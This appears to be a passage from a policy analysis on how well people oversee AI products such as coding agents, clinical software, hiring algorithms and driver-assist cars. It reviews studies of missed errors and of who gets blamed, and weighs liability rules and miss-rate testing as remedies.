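In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about their habits. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The answers are self-reported, and the sample is not representative of developers in general. But developers have little reason to exaggerate their carelessness,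 so the true share may well be higher.

One explanation is that checking code is a recognised part of the job, with its own tools and conventions, while an approval prompt interrupts the job. Another is that the prompts are uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reported problems partly to the user's review. In 80 of them the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the script.

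Wu and colleagues cite research in which developers found unfamiliar code from agents hard to review, and sometimes took passing tests as proof that it worked. They also cite an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe it was secure. Neither study reports how often reviewers miss errors, but the second suggests that developers' own accounts of how well they checked something are unreliable.

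### Overseers of a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested oversight of a different sort of error, discrimination, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues). The study recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked well.

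A third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told both AI groups which kind they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference, since the professionals followed the two AIs equally often. Without an AI, they had somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. Italians were also at a disadvantage with the generic AI.

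The professionals often ignored the AI. Even when it graded one applicant much higher than the other, they chose that applicant in only about 55% of cases, and most would have earned more by always following its recommendation. The researchers describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The discriminatory AI still changed who got the job, because a small influence on each decision adds up over thousands of them. An overseer can therefore reject many recommendations and still fail to correct a bias in them.

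The incentives weaken the result somewhat. The professionals earned money for choosing productive workers and reliable borrowers but nothing for being fair, and the generic AI was the better of the two at predicting performance. Recruiters paid to be fair might have resisted more. But real employers mostly reward performance too, and in follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

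### How planted errors differ from real ones

The experiments probably exaggerate how often products make errors and understate how often overseers miss them. Dratsch's radiologists saw wrong advice in 30% of the cases that followed the introductory ones, and the physicians in Pakistan who got flawed advice saw it in half of their cases. A product with that many errors would not stay on the market for long. If people miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, miss rates for good products could be higher than in these studies. Anthropic's study had the rarest errors, with one dangerous command in a whole session, and the highest miss rate, though differences in the task and the stakes could explain that.

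A doctor in an experiment with a fictional patient has less reason to check the product's output than one who will see the patient again next week. Hospitals also have pharmacists, nurses and follow-up appointments that can catch errors the doctor misses. Most experiments last only an hour or two, which is too short to show whether overseers would learn over several months where a product tends to fail, or come to trust it completely. The firms that sell these products could find out, because many of them can see what their users approve, override and undo.

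### Conditions for successful oversight

Overseers need enough time to catch an error, and most of the people in these studies had it. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, and over half of the drivers in NHTSA's table had at least five seconds. A maker that gives its users plenty of time has met a minimum requirement and deserves little credit for it.

Information that doesn't come from the product's own recommendation seems to make more difference. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke a rule set by the user. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests. With the exact details of the action, the user's original rule and a log of the agent's actions so far, they approved 32.5%. With the same facts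 arranged to show what the action would lead to, they approved 24.2%, although that last improvement could be chance. They also turned down slightly more harmless requests with this last version, and the typical decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the ordinary prompt. At that rate, a developer who sees 100 prompts a day would spend nearly half an hour more on them.

Overseers also do better when they already have their own view. Anthropic's users approve nearly all of the agent's commands but reject 39% of its plans. Developers can compare a plan with what they want built, but they may have no opinion about a line of shell script. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions child-welfare staff who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm, possibly because they had information about the families that the algorithm lacked.

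Overseers in almost all of these studies could override the AI, but that power achieved little on its own. Gaudeul and colleagues' participants could reject any recommendation with one click, but they asked for guidance on when they should, and they did not want to challenge their employers' policies. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the full report on the experiment, recommends written guidelines for overriding and a way for overseers to justify their decisions to override.

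The participants also complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. The evidence that feedback helps is mixed. The Parliament Magazine article describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Feedback is also scarce in the products that need it, because an overseer of a good product may go for months without learning of an error they missed.

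Airports partly address this with X-ray machines that sometimes add a fake weapon to the image of a real bag, then immediately show the screener whether they caught it. This gives screeners more targets and feedback, and lets the airport calculate a miss rate. Vendors of coding agents could do something similar, since Anthropic's experiment changed only the text of a prompt and never ran the dangerous command. Clinical software could include test cases with invented patients. Carmakers have fewer options, because they can't safely make a car miss a stop sign on a public road to test its driver.

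## The argument that nominal oversight moves blame without lowering risk

A company that could measure how often its users miss errors has little reason to do so if the users take the blame for whatever they miss. That is one part of a broader case against relying on human overseers, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Overseers often can't catch the errors they are supposed to catch.
2. When one of those errors hurts someone, people blame the overseer anyway.
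3. A maker that escapes blame has less reason to make errors rarer.
4. So nominal oversight moves blame from the maker to the overseer without lowering the risk.

The steps come from different authors, who were often writing about pilots, nuclear plants or government offices and not about products in a shop.

### Moral crumple zones and liability shields

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

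One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Misleading information in the control room led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. It later emerged that managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident.

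Certification rules can also shift blame to the human supervisor. Elish describes how an aircraft's autopilot meets its standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it does so and the crew then loses control, as happened on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, only the crew can be said to have malfunctioned. The Level 2 label shifts blame to drivers in much the same way.

Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, but she thinks public blame can influence liability through press coverage and official reports. People who blame themselves for an accident, such as a driver who thinks "I wasn't looking," may also never use their legal rights.

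*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), which examined 41 policies from around the world, is the main source for the claim that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. The policies also let agencies and vendors promote an algorithm, then shift responsibility to its human overseers when it is criticized. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then called it a mere "second opinion" when people objected. In Detroit, after police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

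*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) explains why lawmakers keep writing such policies. They see that a machine lacks judgment, add a person who has some, and forget that working with the machine changes how the person behaves. The article calls this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". It lists nine roles the person might have, several of which have little to do with catching errors, such as explaining a decision, slowing it down, or just taking the blame. If the law doesn't specify the role, nobody can tell whether the person is performing it.

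Crootof and colleagues think blaming the overseer may be legitimate if the overseer has "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. This is a useful test, and much stricter than asking whether the manual told the user to pay attention.

Tschider (2024) argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that a person in the loop can't make up for poor design, but can shield the designer from a lawsuit. The company blames human error, the case focuses on what the user did, and nobody examines the product properly. Contracts make this worse by requiring consumers to supervise AI they don't understand. Tschider would move liability to the people "outside the loop" who design, train and test the system.

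### Lower than what?

Oversight sometimes works, as it did when child-welfare staff corrected an algorithm's advice and in the Swedish breast-screening trial. These successes are consistent with a claim about what "often" happens, but they limit it, so anyone who applies the claim to a product has to show that the oversight of that product is nominal.

Taken literally, the conclusion is also false. Even the testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped about 14% of the dangerous commands. An overseer who catches one error in seven makes a product less risky than it would be with no overseer.

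The right baseline for this argument is what the maker would have done if it had nobody else to blame. Suppose a product makes 100 dangerous errors a year and its overseers catch 14, leaving 86. If the maker would have halved the errors had there been no overseers to blame, only 50 would have remained. Relying on overseers has then added 36 harmful errors, even though they did catch 14. Green similarly complains that governments adopt algorithms with human oversight when they should have fixed or rejected them.

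It is hard to know what a maker would have done, and the answer won't always support the critics. Elish herself notes that automation has made flying much safer, so blame can fall on the wrong person even as the risk goes down.

### Whom people blame

Experiments give some support to the claim that overseers attract blame. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. In some crashes only one driver made a mistake, for example when the second driver took over from a main driver who was on a safe course. People then put more blame on the driver who made the mistake, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, because the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the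 second driver did nothing, people blamed the machine less.

When a supervised car runs a stop sign while its driver looks at a phone, both the car and the driver have made a mistake. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient on the car in such cases, and suggest that national law should set safety standards instead. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, one of the researchers, Iyad Rahwan, predicted that the public and perhaps the courts would tend to absolve the technology, and with it the carmakers. It is uncertain whether the carmakers would be absolved too, because people may hesitate to blame a machine that can't know any better but not a company whose employees can.

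Later studies have had mixed results. In 2022 Niek Beckers and colleagues tested whether people take into account how hard it is to supervise an automated car. Participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, and still blamed the driver most. But in experiments published the same year, Peng Liu and Yong Du found that people judged a crash more harshly when the automation caused it than when the human did, and put more blame on the automation and its creators.

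These results can both be right. Liu and Du compared crashes caused by the machine with crashes caused by the human. People may blame a machine heavily when it alone fails, but much less when a careless human also fails. That would benefit the makers of supervised products, whose machines nearly always operate alongside a human. The Florida verdict fits this pattern, though the jury also ordered Tesla to pay damages.

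In a 2025 study of blame in medicine, published in the journal NEJM AI, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to imagine they were jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The researchers varied what participants learned about the AI.

| What the mock jurors learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
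| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |
| The AI found the bleed, but half of its alerts are false alarms | 49% |

The case where the AI also missed the bleed most closely resembles an overseer failing to catch a product's error. Half of the mock jurors still sided against the radiologist, and the difference from the case without AI could easily be due to chance. But the jurors judged only the radiologist, so the study can't show how much they would have blamed the AI's maker.

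It does show that overruling a correct alert is legally risky. A radiologist who worries about lawsuits has a reason to follow the AI's alerts even when their own judgment is better. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a similar problem for social workers, who can be blamed for ignoring the data if they override the algorithm and a child is hurt, or for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates. Blame can therefore make oversight more nominal, because an overseer who is afraid to disagree with the machine is a weak check on it.

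### When blame returns to the maker

Elish gives a counterexample to her own theory of moral crumple zones. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians had no way of knowing, because the screen wrongly indicated that the machine hadn't delivered the dose. Lawsuits targeted the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the story became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the machine. Elish expects moral crumple zones mostly in the immediate aftermath of a well-publicised accident, before anyone has traced the fault.

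Courts and regulators can shift blame from the human supervisor back to the maker, but they need time and access to the machine's data. According to Crootof and colleagues, Boeing at first blamed the pilots for the 737 MAX crashes, but it later agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of fraud conspiracy. Tesla recalled Autopilot only after a long investigation of crashes involving inattentive drivers.

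Even a company that avoids blame in court may suffer for an accident. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to classify her correctly, and the car's built-in emergency braking was disabled while Uber's system was driving. Uber settled with her family. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had apparently been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide, and the driver later pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. The case looks like a clear example of a moral crumple zone, but Arizona also suspended Uber's tests, and Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020. Its rivals probably did not conclude that having a safety driver would protect them from the consequences of an accident.

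The US Navy seems to have learned less from the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which killed ten sailors. The display showing which station was steering used such small type that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control. Crootof and colleagues report that the Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system. The Navy eventually decided to replace the touchscreens with physical controls, but it did so because sailors had complained about the touchscreens in surveys.

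Reputation gives makers the strongest incentive to prevent accidents when those accidents are visible. A fatal car crash makes the news and leaves a log, and a regulator can order a recall. If a doctor doesn't notice that a program's advice about one patient is bad, probably nobody will connect the error with a similar one at another hospital, especially if the software is exempt from incident reporting. The claim that escaping blame weakens a maker's incentives is therefore more convincing for products whose errors nobody counts than for cars.

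### The economics of shared precaution

Economists have a standard way of analysing accidents that two parties can both prevent. They add what the maker spends on precautions (*x*), what the overseer's effort costs (*y*), and the expected harm, which is the probability of an accident times the loss *L*:

total cost = *x* + *y* + *p*(*x*, *y*) × *L*

The best outcome is the one with the lowest total cost, whoever pays it. In this invented example, the amounts are per car per year, and only bystanders are harmed.

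| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Driver only | $200 | $600 | $800 |
| Maker only | $300 | $400 | $700 |
| Both | $500 | $150 | $650 |

It is best if both take precautions. Whether they do depends on who has to pay for the harm and whether drivers can stay attentive at all.

| Who pays for the harm | Total cost if drivers can stay attentive | Total cost if they can't |
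|---|---|---|
| The driver | $800 | $1,000 |
| The maker | $700 | $700 |
| The maker, unless the driver was inattentive | $650 | $1,000 |

If the driver always pays for the harm, the maker saves nothing by spending $300 to reduce it, so it doesn't spend the money. If the maker always pays, it spends the $300, but drivers stop making an effort. Making the maker pay unless the driver was inattentive gives the best result when drivers can do the job. Drivers make the effort because it costs them less than paying for the harm. The maker can't count on drivers being careless, so it spends $300 to reduce the harm it must pay for from $600 to $150.

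The same rule works badly when oversight is nominal. If no driver can stay attentive, every driver is at fault, so the maker never pays and takes no precautions. The total is $1,000, the same as if nobody had tried to prevent anything. This example illustrates the critics' argument, and it shows that the rule's success depends heavily on whether people can stay attentive, which the maker's instructions can't change.

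American juries usually divide the fault instead of excusing the maker completely. Suppose drivers can't stay attentive, and courts treat a car without the $300 precaution as defective. The maker then owes its share of $1,000, so the precaution pays for itself if that share is above 30%. The 33% in the Florida verdict would be just enough, even without punitive damages. But if only half of the victims sue and win, the maker expects to pay $165 at that share, which is less than the precaution costs.

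The argument also depends on what buyers know. Drivers who knew that they couldn't stay attentive and would have to pay for the harm would pay $300 more for a car that cut their expected bill from $1,000 to $400. If buyers were perfectly informed, it wouldn't matter much whom the law held liable. But real buyers don't know how often the car makes errors, and those who expect to catch nearly all of them will see little point in paying for better monitoring.

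In 1970 Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic analysis of law, proposed a simpler rule: make the cheapest cost avoider pay, without judging everyone's care. In the example, that is the maker, which can reduce the total cost to $700 by acting alone, while the driver can reduce it only to $800. The total is $50 higher than in the best outcome, but the rule works whether or not drivers can stay attentive.

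Htin applies the idea to AI developers, arguing that it costs much less to make a system understandable once than to have every user struggle to check an opaque one. If a hospital buys AI to find tumours in patterns that no human can see, a doctor can't check its findings by eye. The argument seems right for errors the machine itself makes. It is less clear for a driver who picks up a phone, since leaving the phone alone takes very little effort.

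### Would overseers stop trying?

Making the maker pay could make overseers careless, and in the example it does. The total cost is still lower than when drivers are liable, but bystanders suffer $400 of harm, compared with $150 if both sides took care.

How much this matters depends on how far liability changes what overseers do. Most of them have other reasons to be careful. Drivers can die in their own cars, doctors can lose their licences, and developers can lose a database. Insurance already pays for much of the harm drivers cause. People don't decide to let their attention drift, so the threat of a lawsuit probably can't do much to prevent it.

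Liability is more likely to influence choices people make, such as covering the cabin camera or switching the system on when drunk. A sensible reform would keep the overseer liable for those choices. Courts could find it hard to tell which acts were deliberate, but juries already have to decide whether a driver was reckless or just distracted.

### Making the maker pay while the system drives

The simplest remedy is to hold the maker liable for any crash its system causes while driving, without proof of a defect. An injured pedestrian could then collect from the maker without hiring experts to propose a safer design.

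In the example, the maker would spend $700 per car per year on precautions and compensation, or about $58 a month, and would presumably add it to the price. Drivers' insurers already pay for part of the harm, so lower premiums could offset some of the increase. But attentive drivers would pay as much as inattentive ones unless the maker used its data to charge them differently.

Htin opposes strict liability for AI for much the same reasons as the Chamber of Commerce gave in the Tesla appeal, and adds that it could stifle open-source development. Under negligence, a developer who takes reasonable care can avoid liability. The objection is stronger for a volunteer who writes a coding tool than for a carmaker that sells its system by subscription and can spread the cost of liability over all its customers.

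The rule must also define when the system is driving. Autopilot shut itself off just before the Florida crash, so a rule that applied only if the system was on at impact would have excused Tesla. NHTSA's crash-reporting order deals with this by covering crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Clinical software has no equivalent period of control, because the doctor makes the final decision and the program only influences it.

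### The user in charge in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes responsibility away from the person in the driver's seat, but only in cars that don't need supervision. The government can authorise a car as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally with nobody controlling it or monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". Authorised cars must drive at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers.

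While such a car drives itself, the person who could take the controls is a "user in charge". They can't be prosecuted for the way it drives, for example if it runs a red light. A licensed company, the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator for the car's driving and can be fined or lose its authorisation. The user still has to be insured and fit to drive, and becomes responsible again if the car asks them to take over and the time allowed runs out.

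An earlier Act, from 2018, covers compensation separately. When a self-driving car causes an accident, the car's insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. The insurer, rather than the victim, then has to argue with the manufacturer about whether the car was defective.

Under this scheme, nobody can count an inattentive human behind the wheel as reducing the risk. A car that needs constant monitoring fails the test, even if its manual repeatedly tells the driver to pay attention. But the driver of a car that fails gets no immunity and remains as responsible as before. The part of the Act most relevant to Level 2 cars is probably its ban on marketing that could confuse people about whether a car can drive itself.

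The main drawback is delay. A maker has to prove that its car can do without a supervisor, which is much harder than selling it with one, and the state has to set up a regulator that can judge the proof. In 2025 the government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. If self-driving cars turn out to be much safer than people, some people will die during the delay who would otherwise have lived. The Act may also encourage makers to keep selling supervised systems, because those leave the liability with the driver.

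The request to take over is another weak point. Someone who has been reading for an hour gets a short warning and becomes the driver again, perhaps just as the situation gets difficult. If the time allowed is too short, the driver will again be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they had little chance to prevent.

### Proving that overseers catch errors

Green's remaining remedy would address nominal oversight directly by barring a government agency from relying on human oversight until it has evidence that the oversight works. The agency would first run laboratory tests of how ordinary people use the algorithm, then test the staff who will use it, and keep monitoring them afterwards. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before it could use the system.

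Htin puts a similar burden on developers, who would have to show that their tool is "capable of being overseen". If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume that the developer was negligent unless it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. This rule would be easy to administer, but a company can follow such a standard and keep excellent records while its users still miss most of the errors, so a measured miss rate would be better evidence.

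For clinical software, that measurement wouldn't be very expensive. Suppose a maker plants 140 errors and doctors miss 21 of them, or 15%. The maker could then be 95% confident that the true miss rate is no higher than about 21%. To keep errors realistically rare, it might plant one error per 100 cases, so the test would need 14,000 cases. At three minutes each, that is 700 hours of doctors' time, or $105,000 at $150 an hour. A large company could easily afford that, but a start-up might find it hard, especially if it had to repeat the test after every major update. Carmakers would pay more because they would need simulators or test tracks.

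A maker could also cheat by choosing unusually careful testers or easily spotted errors, so someone independent would have to choose both, as Green's call for outside review implies. Like any experiment with planted errors, the test would give only an estimate.

A product that fails the test could still be sold, but the law could stop the maker from using the overseer's inattention to reduce what it owes an injured bystander, unless the maker had shown that people in the overseer's position usually catch errors of that kind. In the example, this rule would give a total of $650 where drivers can stay attentive and $700 where they can't, plus the cost of the tests. It would also give the company that can most easily find out the miss rate a reason to do so.

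Published test results might help overseers too. Mock jurors became much more lenient towards the radiologist who had overruled the AI once they knew that half of its alerts were false alarms.
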